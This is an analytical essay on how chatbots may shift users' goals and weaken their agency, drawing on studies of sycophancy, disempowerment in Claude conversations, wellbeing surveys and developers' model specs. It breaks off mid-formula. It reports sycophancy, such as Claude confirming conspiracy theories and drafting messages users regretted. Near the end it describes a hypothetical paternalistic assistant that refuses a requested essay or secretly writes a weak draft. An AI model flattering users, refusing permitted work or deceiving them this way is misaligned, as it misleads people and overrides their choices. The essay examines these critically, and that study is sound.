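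The episode is good evidence that a company can train a model towards what people like in the moment and get a result it doesn't want. The update was live for only a few days, so the episode is weak evidence that anyone's preferences changed. OpenAI also changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed to the result.

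Other studies also suggest that people rate agreement highly. Participants in both experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic replies about 9% better. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them or was easy to talk to. These people had exchanged only a few messages with each AI, so they probably liked agreement already. The training loop may therefore amplify an existing taste rather than create a new one.

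Ratings also come too early to reflect many consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at thumbs ratings for conversations in which Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this received more positive ratings than average. But when there were signs that Claude had actually distorted someone's value judgements or actions, ratings were well below average. People rated whole conversations rather than single replies, so it is unclear what they approved of.

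### Whose preferences should count?

Training a model to give people what they want is harder if the model's answers affect what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this problem formally. Standard methods represent a person's preferences with a reward function, a rule that scores each thing the AI does, and assume that it stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change. In simplified form:

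θ_{t+1} = f(θ_t, a_t)

θ_t is the person's state at time t, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a_t is what the AI does. The full version also includes the state of the world and an element of chance. Because each θ comes with its own reward function, the same action can be good by one set of preferences and bad by another.

Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Suppose he values each exchange with conspiracy theories at −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones, and each exchange without them at 0. Over three exchanges, the totals are:

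| What the AI does | By Bob's original preferences | By his preferences at the time | By his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows him conspiracy theories every time | −300 | +100 | +300 |
| Never shows him any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An AI trained on Bob's original preferences would leave him alone, but one trained on either of the other totals would turn him into a conspiracy theorist and, by its own measure, serve him well. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the middle column, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to the last column, because a reply may already have persuaded people by the time they rate it.

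Sticking to someone's original preferences isn't reliable either. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI faithful to his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. The researchers compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. Each one either risked encouraging influence that people wouldn't want or was so cautious that the AI could do very little. One option allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no AI at all, which in Bob's case means the AI can do nothing.

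The same problem can arise gradually. The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of how fast real people change. Let θ be how much the bakery owner wants to sell, from 0 (definitely keep the bakery) to 1 (definitely sell), and let r be how strongly ChatGPT's answers lean towards selling. Suppose each exchange moves her a tenth of the way from her current position to the AI's:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + 0.1(r − θ_t)

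If she starts at θ₀ = 0.2 and the answers stay at r = 0.8, she moves to 0.26 after one exchange and 0.314 after two. After ten, she is at 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.59, which means she has gone from wanting to keep the bakery to slightly preferring to sell it.

We can score answers by how close they are to what she wants, using 1 − |r − θ|. Answers at 0.8 score 0.40 by her original preferences and 0.79 by the preferences she has after ten exchanges. Answers that stay at 0.2, where she began, score 1.00 by her original preferences and 0.61 by her later ones. So at the start she would have chosen the answers that left her preferences unchanged, but after ten exchanges she would choose the ones that changed them.

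The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each exchange moved her a hundredth of the way instead of a tenth, she would be at only 0.26 after ten exchanges, but at 0.58 after a hundred. If her friends and family pulled her back towards 0.2 as strongly as ChatGPT pulled her towards 0.8, she would settle at 0.5. Real preferences may also move in jumps. In the three-week sycophancy trial, the shift in whom people would ask for advice appeared early and then persisted, whereas under this equation it would build up gradually.

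### Have these effects lasted for months?

Researchers have seen criteria drift, prompt adaptation, opinion change from drafts, and the effects of agreement on people's sense of being right within a single session. The changes in advice-seeking and social satisfaction lasted through a three-week trial. None of these experiments followed people for months. Suh and colleagues did a year-long follow-up, but they tested five weeks of emotional use as a whole rather than any one of these mechanisms.

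*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual tests of language models would miss a gradual change of goals. Those tests mostly cover a single session and assume that the user has a definite goal and a stable personality. Such a test could give ChatGPT full marks for each of the bakery owner's conversations, from the supplier emails in January to the buyout letter in autumn, because it would compare each answer with whatever she wanted that day. Current training methods have the same limitation because they account for people's immediate preferences but not for how those preferences change over time.

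The same words can also mean different things depending on how they are spread over time. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may be curiosity about the subject, but one mention a week for ten weeks could be a sign of serious trouble. A system that processes each session separately can't distinguish these cases.

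Longer studies are also difficult. Randomised trials typically last only weeks, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are reading their chats. Researchers can instead have a language model simulate a user over a long period, but these simulations tend to become less realistic the longer they run.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for new research and don't measure how often people's goals change. They also note that goals shift over months for reasons such as age, personality and circumstances. If the bakery owner wants to sell by autumn, ChatGPT may have persuaded her, or she may have had a bad summer and grown tired of getting up at four in the morning.

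## When does a change of goals reduce a person's agency?

People's goals change all the time, and usually nothing has gone wrong. Someone who joins a choir to meet people may end up caring about Bach, and many parents want different things once they have a child. If a friend had spent a year of evening phone calls persuading the bakery owner to sell, we might think the advice was bad, but we wouldn't normally say that she had lost control of her life. So even proof that ChatGPT changed what she wants would not show that it harmed her.

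The harm to look for is a loss of agency, meaning a person's capacity to form, examine and act on goals they regard as their own. Philosophers have proposed several tests that could help identify such a loss, though they developed them for cases such as addiction, parenthood and fitness trackers.

### Four tests applied to one bakery

Suppose in January the bakery owner wants to keep the shop, mainly because she loves the regulars. In spring, her bank refuses her a loan to buy out her brother, and she stops discussing the idea with ChatGPT. In summer, ChatGPT suggests a table that scores her choices on income, free time and risk, and she goes back to it most evenings. By December she wants to sell. When a friend asks, she says she has thought about it carefully and is glad she feels this way.

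*Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) examines how people fit their preferences to what is available, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. It happens without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate effort to be content with what one has. It also differs from learning, because adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change back, while preferences that come from experience of both options tend to last. If the bank offers the loan after all and the bakery owner immediately wants to keep the shop, she had probably stopped wanting it because she couldn't have it. This test can fail, because a preference that began as sour grapes may have become a habit by the time the loan arrives.

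Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, focuses on whether people want to have the desires that move them. He contrasts an addict who hates the craving with one who welcomes it. Both take the drug, but only the first acts on a desire they would rather not act on. AI users can have similar conflicts. A lawyer in Israel told Anthropic's interviewer that they use AI to review contracts and save time, but fear losing the ability to read on their own. The bakery owner has no such conflict because she is glad to have the desires she has.

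But a year of agreeable answers may have produced both her wish to sell and her gladness. She would still pass Frankfurt's test, which considers only her present attitudes. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, John Christman (1991) therefore adds the condition that she would not have resisted the change if she had paid attention to how it was happening. If she learned that the buyout disappeared from her conversations after one message about a loan, she might not mind, or she might be furious.

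*Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) describes choices that change the chooser. Someone without children can't know what having one will be like for them, and having one may also change what they care about. Their present preferences are a poor guide because they don't know what they are judging, and their future preferences depend on what they choose. Paul suggests that people can still choose reasonably by deciding whether they want to discover who they would become. The bakery owner signed up to translate emails and never had the opportunity to decide whether to let a year of conversations change her. But talking about her brother was hardly a new experience for her, so selling the bakery is a better example of what Paul has in mind.

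*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how simplified versions of people's values can replace the originals. Someone buys a fitness tracker to get healthier, and after a few months they care about their step count. Nguyen worries that a ready-made measure suits whoever designed it, or people in general, and that someone who adopts it stops adjusting their values to their own life. The bakery owner's table has columns for income, free time and risk, but none for the regular customers.

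| Test | Result for the bakery owner | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Elster: did she stop wanting something because she couldn't have it? | Probably yes | She still wants to sell after the bank offers the loan |
| Frankfurt: does she want to have this desire? | Yes, so there is no problem | She starts to wish she didn't want to sell |
| Paul: could she decide whether to let the experience change her? | No, if it changed her deeply | She noticed the change early and chose to carry on |
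| Nguyen: has a simpler measure replaced what she cared about? | Yes | She gives the regulars their due and still wants to sell |

Frankfurt's test finds no problem in her case and the other tests do, but a different example would reverse this. Suppose she still wants to keep the bakery and never made a table, but she opens ChatGPT every evening without really deciding to, and wishes she phoned her friends instead. Only Frankfurt's test would detect a problem here, because she has lost no options and adopted no crude measure.

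The tests also need evidence that is hard to get. A log might contain the scoring table, but it can't show what she would want if the bank changed its mind, or whether she is glad to want it. So far, researchers have instead looked for warning signs in conversations and asked people directly.

### Looking for warning signs in conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues turned some of these ideas into labels that a language model can apply. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first when they care more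 about nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

The researchers define "values" as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, so a new taste in fonts doesn't count. They also don't consider deferring to an adviser or losing a skill disempowering in itself, though people often worry about both. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where they want to go.

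The study covers 1.5 million conversations on Claude's website from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, occasionally asking for Claude's opinion counted as mild, regularly asking it to decide right and wrong as moderate, and systematically handing over moral judgement as severe.

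More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
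| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

*Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, an unofficial summary, provides the severe rates for value judgements and actions, which fit the range in the paper. The last column also includes conversations that the model rated moderate, which is why the figure for actions is as high as the severe rate. At a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be about 76,000. Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors worked, says Claude's influence is helpful in the vast majority of such personal conversations.

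The rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Claude agreed with what people already believed, especially about what someone else was thinking, more often than it invented facts, which was rare. The bakery owner's evening conversations about her brother's motives are close to typical.

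People usually asked for this influence. Nearly everyone in the conversations about value judgements requested a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?", and few argued with the answer. In the conversations about actions, Claude often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, and people seemed to send them unchanged.

### Why is potential different from harm?

Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment because transcripts rarely reveal a person's values. They draw a comparison with doctors, who control prescriptions and much of what patients know about their own illnesses. This makes the potential for disempowerment high, but a good doctor uses that position in the patient's interest.

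Suppose the bakery owner asks Claude to write every message to her brother and sends each one unedited. Those conversations would probably get a high rating for actions, even if the messages are exactly what she means to say. The conversation in which she stopped considering a buyout might get a rating of "none", because Claude only answered a question about loans. The study rated each conversation separately, so it could not detect a change that took a year.

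The researchers found some direct signs of harm. Some people wrote that they regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, for example by ending relationships, and most of them still believed the theories afterward.

The researchers think the true rates of harm are probably higher, since people who regret a message may never go back to tell Claude. Regret is likely undercounted for this reason, but the model's false alarms could make the figures too high, especially for rare harms. Suppose 500 conversations in a million contain a severe distortion, and a model finds all of them but also flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 1,500 conversations, and two thirds of those would be mistakes. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

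They also found higher rates of potential and actual distortion in conversations where people depended on Claude, deferred to it, felt attached to it or were going through a crisis. Some of that link must come from the labelling, because "Tell me what to do" counts towards both deferring to the AI and handing over decisions, and the same model applied both labels to the same text.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has a similar limit, because its transcripts could not show whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. It examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when people pushed back and 9% when they did not. Arguing with the AI may therefore be a poor way for people to protect their agency, since it seems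 to make the AI agree with them more. But 22% of people mentioned that they had also consulted friends, family, professionals or other sources.

### Did the warning signs become more common?

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that people rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They chose rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than others. The share with moderate or severe potential to reduce the user's agency rose over the year, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain all of the increase.

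The researchers suggest that the rise may have happened because people became more willing to confide in Claude or ask its advice as they got used to it. That is the kind of individual change that matters here, but the researchers did not follow individuals, and other explanations fit equally well. For example, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the rise, though the rise took place over several months.

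The people who rated conversations may have changed too. Suppose 100 people each rate a conversation, 50 because Claude made a basic mistake and four because the conversation had potential for disempowerment. If a better model makes half as many mistakes, only 75 people leave ratings. The same four conversations then make up 5.3% of rated conversations instead of 4%.

People rated such conversations highly even when Claude had apparently led them to believe something false. They can't mark Claude down for a belief they don't know is false. A thumbs-up is also much weaker than the endorsement Frankfurt had in mind. It shows that someone liked a conversation, but they might still wish they didn't have such conversations every night.

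### Asking people how they are doing

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) asked Claude users about their lives and compared the answers with records of their use. It found that how people approached AI tended to matter more for their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September, according to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. The survey measured life satisfaction, relationships, how capable people felt, and self-knowledge (how well they knew their own views and how they made decisions).

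Anthropic also asked how deliberately people used AI. In March, 86% agreed that their use was a considered choice and 76% that they could control it, but 38% said they sometimes used AI from habit rather than need. People who used AI more deliberately scored higher on every measure of wellbeing, with correlations of 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for feeling capable and 0.17 for life satisfaction. Time spent on Claude's website, days of use, number of conversations and how long people had been users had almost no relationship with any of these measures. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, concludes that intention matters rather than time spent.

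That claim is too strong, because a correlation of 0.36 means that self-knowledge and how deliberately people said they used AI share only about 13% of their variation (0.36² ≈ 0.13). The two sets of questions also overlap, since people who see themselves as careful decision-makers will probably say that they make their own decisions and that they use AI deliberately. When Anthropic adjusted for people's tendency to rate themselves highly on everything, the links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but the other two weakened. The direction of cause is also uncertain because, as Anthropic suggests, people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI.

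The follow-up is more useful for studying change because it compares the same people over time. Their overall score for deliberate use did not change significantly, but they agreed significantly less than before that their use was a considered choice and that they could control it. These declines are worrying because the two questions are the closest any large survey has come to Frankfurt's test. Reported self-knowledge stayed about the same, but people whose goals had shifted without their noticing would still say that they knew their own minds.

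### Do people feel less capable?

Of the four measures of wellbeing, only people's sense of their own capability fell significantly, from an average of 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. The average would fall by the same amount if about one person in eleven dropped a full point and nobody else changed. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27.

凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), another Chinese account, reports the fall of 0.27 as a change in the answers to a single question, about building new skills and knowledge. Both accounts describe it as three times the average fall. Huxiu's reading, that 0.27 refers to the overall score, fits the numbers better, because the overall score fell by 0.09, a third of 0.27, whereas Huxiu reports that the answers about new skills fell by 0.12.

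凤凰网 also argues that AI is not to blame, because changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the fall. But if AI affects light and heavy users alike, the amount of use wouldn't explain the fall even if AI caused it. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, so it can't show whether AI was the cause. September is when many young people start a course or a new job, which could easily make them feel less capable for a while.

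Only 28% of the original participants are in the follow-up. A change in who answered can't explain the fall, since the researchers compared the same 624 people at both times. But those who answered twice may differ from those who didn't, and the original participants were active, paying Claude users.

Anthropic also interviewed 535 people about their skills. Of these, 80% had improved a skill or gained a new one, while 15% described a skill getting worse. That share was 25% among those aged 18 to 24 and 7% among those aged 45 and over. Huxiu reports that 69% of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on AI, compared with 39% of the descriptions of improvements to existing skills.

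People who had handed a skill over to AI, or felt one getting worse, did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than other people rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that they may count AI's abilities as part of their own. Whether losing a skill reduces agency depends on the skill. A programmer who stops writing code by hand can still build the program they want. But some people said their independent thinking had got worse, and people need that to examine their goals.

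*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that the wellbeing study lacks. In randomised experiments with 1,222 people, some had help from an AI on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. When the researchers took the AI away after about ten minutes, these people did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. This bears directly on agency, because acting on a goal often takes persistence. But people who give up on a sum minutes after losing a helper may simply be annoyed, and the experiments don't show whether the effect builds up over months.

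A more basic problem with wellbeing surveys, which goes back to Elster, is that scores can rise because people stop wanting what they have lost. In Anthropic's study, people who felt that AI extended what they could do tended to score slightly higher on wellbeing than those who had accepted it reluctantly. One person in the reluctant group missed writing code by hand but thought there was no going back. Unlike Elster's fox, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, this person still wants the work they gave up. If they stopped missing it, the survey might record that change in preference as an improvement in wellbeing.

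### Is it paternalistic to worry?

The bakery owner could reasonably resent all of this. She bought a tool with no fixed purpose and worked out for herself that it could translate, edit, do sums and listen. That is a better example of agency than using a product as advertised. *Generative AI in the Wild* (2024) takes this view of its participants, who chose and combined tools such as an image generator and Photoshop to suit their own goals. After long experimentation, they developed prompting strategies based on their own ideas of how the AI worked. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) found that artists and designers often avoided structured guidance, partly to keep their creative autonomy, so they might not welcome software that asked whether their goals were really theirs.

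The philosophical tests can also make it too easy to dismiss someone's decision. Anyone who dislikes the bakery owner's decision can say that she has adapted to her circumstances or relied on a table instead of thinking for herself. If she replies that she has considered it carefully, they can say that a person in her position would believe that. This gives other people a lot of power over her, because she can't pass the test by giving reasons.

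*Who's in Charge?* accepts much of this. It says that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that replaces a user's judgement with its own risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good. It also allows that the high ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Developers' written rules on user autonomy have to deal with the same tension.

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, reply that chatbots offer an "illusion of high user agency". A user can type anything, but a chatbot usually gives one answer, whereas a search engine lists several sources that might disagree. The user can't see which views the answer leaves out, and has to think to ask for them. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which models from several companies were asked for a metaphor for time, and all gave one of the same two metaphors.

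A tool that permits almost any use may still lead people to explore less. One reason, described in *FocusGen* (2026), is that people can only ask for what they can imagine, which researchers call the "gulf of envisioning". The bakery owner can't ask about selling the shop to her staff if she has never heard of anyone doing it. The WildChat users Zhu and colleagues followed also settled on a few phrasings within about five sessions, which may limit what they come across later. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) adds that people who start by editing a polished result become "reactive curators rather than active authors", because the result anchors them.

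The evidence for the paradox is mixed, though. *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI* (2023) examined the logs of two image generators. People who had only an empty text box for prompts tried a wide range of ideas. Where the software also let people make variations of an image without a new prompt, exploration slowed, prompts became simpler and people saw a narrower range of content. These image tools are old, and the two may have attracted different kinds of users, but the finding is relevant to chatbots because they often end an answer by suggesting a convenient next step.

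The objection and the reply are compatible. It would be paternalistic to overrule the bakery owner or steer her back to what she wanted in January. Telling her what her conversations have left out is much less paternalistic, because it requires no view about what she ought to want. A friend could mention in December that she might pay her brother in instalments, and ask what she would miss about the shop. If she still wants to sell after that, there is little reason to doubt that the goal is hers.

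## What can designers do, and what has been shown to work?

Chatbot designers have to choose an approach for millions of people without seeing how each one reacts. They can help people find their own good uses for the tool, help them keep their use deliberate, or change how the model responds. The best evidence concerns deliberate use, but much of it comes from classrooms and phone apps rather than from months of chatbot use.

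### Leaving room for unplanned uses

Dix argued that designers can't plan for unexpected uses but can leave room for them, and offered seven guidelines for doing so. Dix based the guidelines on experience and published work, not experiments, and demonstrated them with two case studies. Dix wrote them 15 years before ChatGPT came out, but all seven apply to it.

First, designers can let users supply their own meanings. On a Mac, people can colour a file red to mean "urgent" or "faulty", because the computer attaches no meaning to the colour. A chat box already gives users much of this freedom, but the features around it may not. If an assistant sorts old chats into "work" and "personal", the bakery owner's letters to her brother fit neither, and she would be better off with her own labels.

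Dix also wants designers to make a system's workings visible. Signal bars on a phone, for example, help people find a spot with better reception. A chatbot could show what it has stored about the user, which files it has read, and how much of a long conversation it can still take in. The students Ammari and colleagues studied had to discover by trial and error that ChatGPT lost track of long sessions. Designers can't make everything visible, though, because, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, even a model's creators can't fully explain how it arrives at an answer.

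Exposing intentions means telling users what a rule is for. Dix's example is an office where one person logs in each morning and everyone shares the session. Sharing may be fine if the login is for security and someone is always at the desk, but not if it is to personalise the system. A chatbot that declines to suggest a dose of medicine could explain why. A user who learns that it lacks the patient's weight can supply it, and one who learns that the developer requires a professional's involvement can ask for help preparing questions for a pharmacist.

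Two more guidelines are to support people without controlling them and to let them plug parts together. Dix warns that optimising a system for one task usually makes other tasks harder. A "business letter" button that asks six set questions would speed up the bakery owner's supplier emails but make it harder to write to her brother. Connections to calendars, documents and other software let users combine parts.

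Dix also encourages designers to help users share their tricks, perhaps through a "tips" button where anyone can add one. This would do little for the law firm assistant who kept his prompts secret, because his problem was what he might lose by sharing them. The last guideline is to learn from what users do. People open paint tins with a screwdriver until somebody designs a proper opener. Similarly, Anthropic built Cowork after people used Claude Code for tasks other than coding.

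These guidelines make it easier to find new uses, but they don't separate good uses from bad ones. For example, gradually coming to ask a chatbot to settle every argument also counts as appropriation.

### Help in the first few sessions

People settle on a few phrasings within about five sessions, so advice given in the second month may come too late. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest that developers guide new users through several ways of working with a chatbot. Many products already display sample requests, but these mostly suggest tasks rather than different ways of doing the same task. A new user might see the same email produced by a direct instruction, by a brainstorm, and by giving the chatbot a role to play.

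They also suggest nudges for people with established habits. If someone uses the same indirect phrasing for several unrelated tasks, the chatbot could offer to show them a more structured request. A dashboard could show people how varied their requests have been and which kinds worked best.

The evidence for these proposals is indirect. People whose early phrasings varied more kept using the chatbot for longer, but nobody had assigned them to vary their phrasing, so the variation may not have caused the longer use. Even if better onboarding made people stay, that would benefit the company but wouldn't show that they had found better uses. The dashboard would also need to know which requests had worked, and success is among the things models label least reliably.

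A new model's release looks like a good time to suggest that users explore, since the 246 WildChat users who tried GPT-4 varied their phrasing again. Zhu and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, that the system should adapt to users' established style and spare them unnecessary effort, because a major update already pushes people to experiment. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, some people found that their usual prompts no longer worked as well. A short note about what has changed might suit both users who are curious and those who are annoyed, but this idea also needs a trial.

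### Reminders and usage summaries

OpenAI introduced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. Anthropic released a more elaborate feature, Reflect, in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), it summarises a person's chats over the past 1, 3, 6 or 12 months, including the main topics and the times of day they use Claude most. It also includes questions, such as what they would like to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster. People can set quiet hours or schedule a break reminder, and can dismiss both.

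Reflect's summary might show the bakery owner that her main subject had changed from flour to her brother. To see it, she would need to have memory switched on and open the settings on the web or in the desktop app, because the summary isn't available in the mobile app. Claude writes the summary, so it can contain mistakes. It also leaves out incognito chats and any conversation connected to a health tool, which may be among the ones people most need to think about. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) notes that it is odd to use Claude to help people decide when not to use Claude. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report any test of whether the feature changes how people use Claude.

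Research on phones gives some idea of what to expect. Hiniker and colleagues (2016) built MyTime, an app that combined time limits, a record of use and a question about the day's goals. In a two-week test, 23 people spent 21% less time on apps they considered a poor use of their time, and no less on the others. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, reports a much larger randomised experiment in which letting people set their own daily limits cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16% over 12 weeks.

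Other effects fade over time. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2018) studied HabitLab, a browser extension meant to reduce time on distracting websites, for example by hiding a news feed. Each measure became less effective as people got used to it. Switching between measures worked better than keeping the same one, but more people then uninstalled the extension. Explaining the switches to users halved the number who uninstalled it.

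Time limits are also less precise for a chatbot than for a phone. People who tried MyTime could restrict only the apps they regretted using. The bakery owner does her accounts and complains about her brother in the same chat window, so a time limit would restrict both. A summary by subject avoids this problem, but it relies on her to act on what she reads.

### Making people think first

Study modes are designed to keep people doing part of the work. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Anthropic and Google offer similar features. The chatbot gives hints, asks questions and checks understanding instead of giving the answer immediately. Users can turn the mode off at any time.

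*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of this approach, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The trial ran in autumn 2023, before agents were common. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise maths with a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT, a tutor version that gave hints, or only their books and notes. Both AI tools used GPT-4.

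During practice, students with the ordinary version scored 48% better than those without AI, and students with the tutor version scored 127% better. All of them then took an exam without AI. Students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor version scored about the same as that group.

Withholding answers therefore seems to have prevented most of the harm, but the students learned no more than they would have from books, however well they did in practice. The tutor also had advantages that a general study mode lacks. Teachers had supplied the solutions and common mistakes for each problem, and students couldn't switch to a version that would give them the answer, whereas students using ChatGPT can turn its study mode off.

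Designers can also make people commit to a view before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other "cognitive forcing functions" in *To Trust or to Think*. Some of their 199 participants had to make a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

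A chatbot could ask what a task is for before starting it. The closest trial tested chatbots that help people set personal goals. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) asked 543 people to set a goal that mattered to them, such as running a marathon or learning Python, and randomly assigned each person to one of five chatbots. The simplest asked two fixed questions. The other four led people through goal setting in steps, and some of these also suggested examples, commented on what the person had written, or did both.

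The researchers judged how specific people's goals were and how good their plans were. A good plan linked an action to a cue, as in "if it is Monday evening, I will go for a run". Guidance helped people write better goals and plans, and personal feedback helped further. Suggested examples had no effect on the main outcomes. None of the chatbots made people more committed to their goals or more likely to say they would act on them.

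This result suggests that a few questions could help the bakery owner state more clearly what she wants from a buyout letter. It is much weaker evidence that they would help her stick to that goal. The people in the trial had also sat down to set a goal, whereas someone who only wants an email translated may find the questions irritating.

### What do Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models?

Most of these features depend on people switching them on or paying attention to them. Developers can also train a model to consider a person's longer-term aims by default. Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents about how they want their models to behave, and both cover cases where a person's request conflicts with what that person is trying to achieve.

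Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude should just write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to moralise. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, described the aim in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026): "We like people looking out for us without being paternalistic."

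OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage on conflicting aims, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that a model fails people if it only follows instructions literally or seeks immediate approval. It adds that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own.

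OpenAI gives the example of an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can point this out and help the user reconsider, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

Both companies want the model to estimate what a person would want on reflection. They differ mainly in how they limit the use of that estimate. Anthropic treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and leaves much of the response to Claude's judgement. OpenAI says explicitly that the model may raise a concern but must leave the decision to the user. In practice the two approaches may often lead to the same answer, since Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's choices about their own lives. OpenAI's new guidance on agency is also a default, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains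 that users can override defaults but not hard rules.

Christman's objection to Frankfurt applies to both, because a model could correctly predict what the bakery owner would say on reflection even if the model's own answers had shaped that view.

It is also hard to tell whether a model follows guidance like this. Anthropic prefers judgement to strict rules because rules can misfire in unexpected situations, but it concedes that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. These documents are good evidence of what the companies intend. The trials of sycophantic and neutral assistants show that a model's manner can affect people, but they didn't test whether either document produces the right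 manner.

### A learner who stops practising

A retired bus driver might tell a chatbot in September that he wants to learn to write essays about his working life, then spend weeks writing drafts and asking for comments. By March he might instead type a few notes about a route or a passenger and ask for a finished essay.

A man who hoped to become a writer might ask an AI assistant to write an essay telling one of his stories. An assistant that takes the request literally will write it within a minute. If he now mainly wants his grandchildren to have the stories, that is the help he needs. If he still hopes to become a writer, he may notice in a year that he has forty essays but can't write one himself.

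A paternalistic assistant refuses to write the essay and sets him an exercise, or secretly writes a weak draft so that he has to fix it. Either might get him practising again, but the assistant may be wrong about what he wants, and he can quickly get the essay from a competitor. Secretly writing a weak draft would also deceive him, and he might conclude that the tool was bad at essays.

An assistant that keeps a user's original aim in mind mentions that he set out to learn and asks whether he wants a finished essay or comments on an opening paragraph he writes himself. If he chooses the essay, it writes the best one it can. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents both recommend roughly this approach. Under Anthropic's test, his stated wish to improve is a reason to doubt that he would endorse having the essay written for him. Under OpenAI's, the assistant can raise that doubt, but the user decides.

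The question costs him a little time, so it is worth asking only if:

p × b > c

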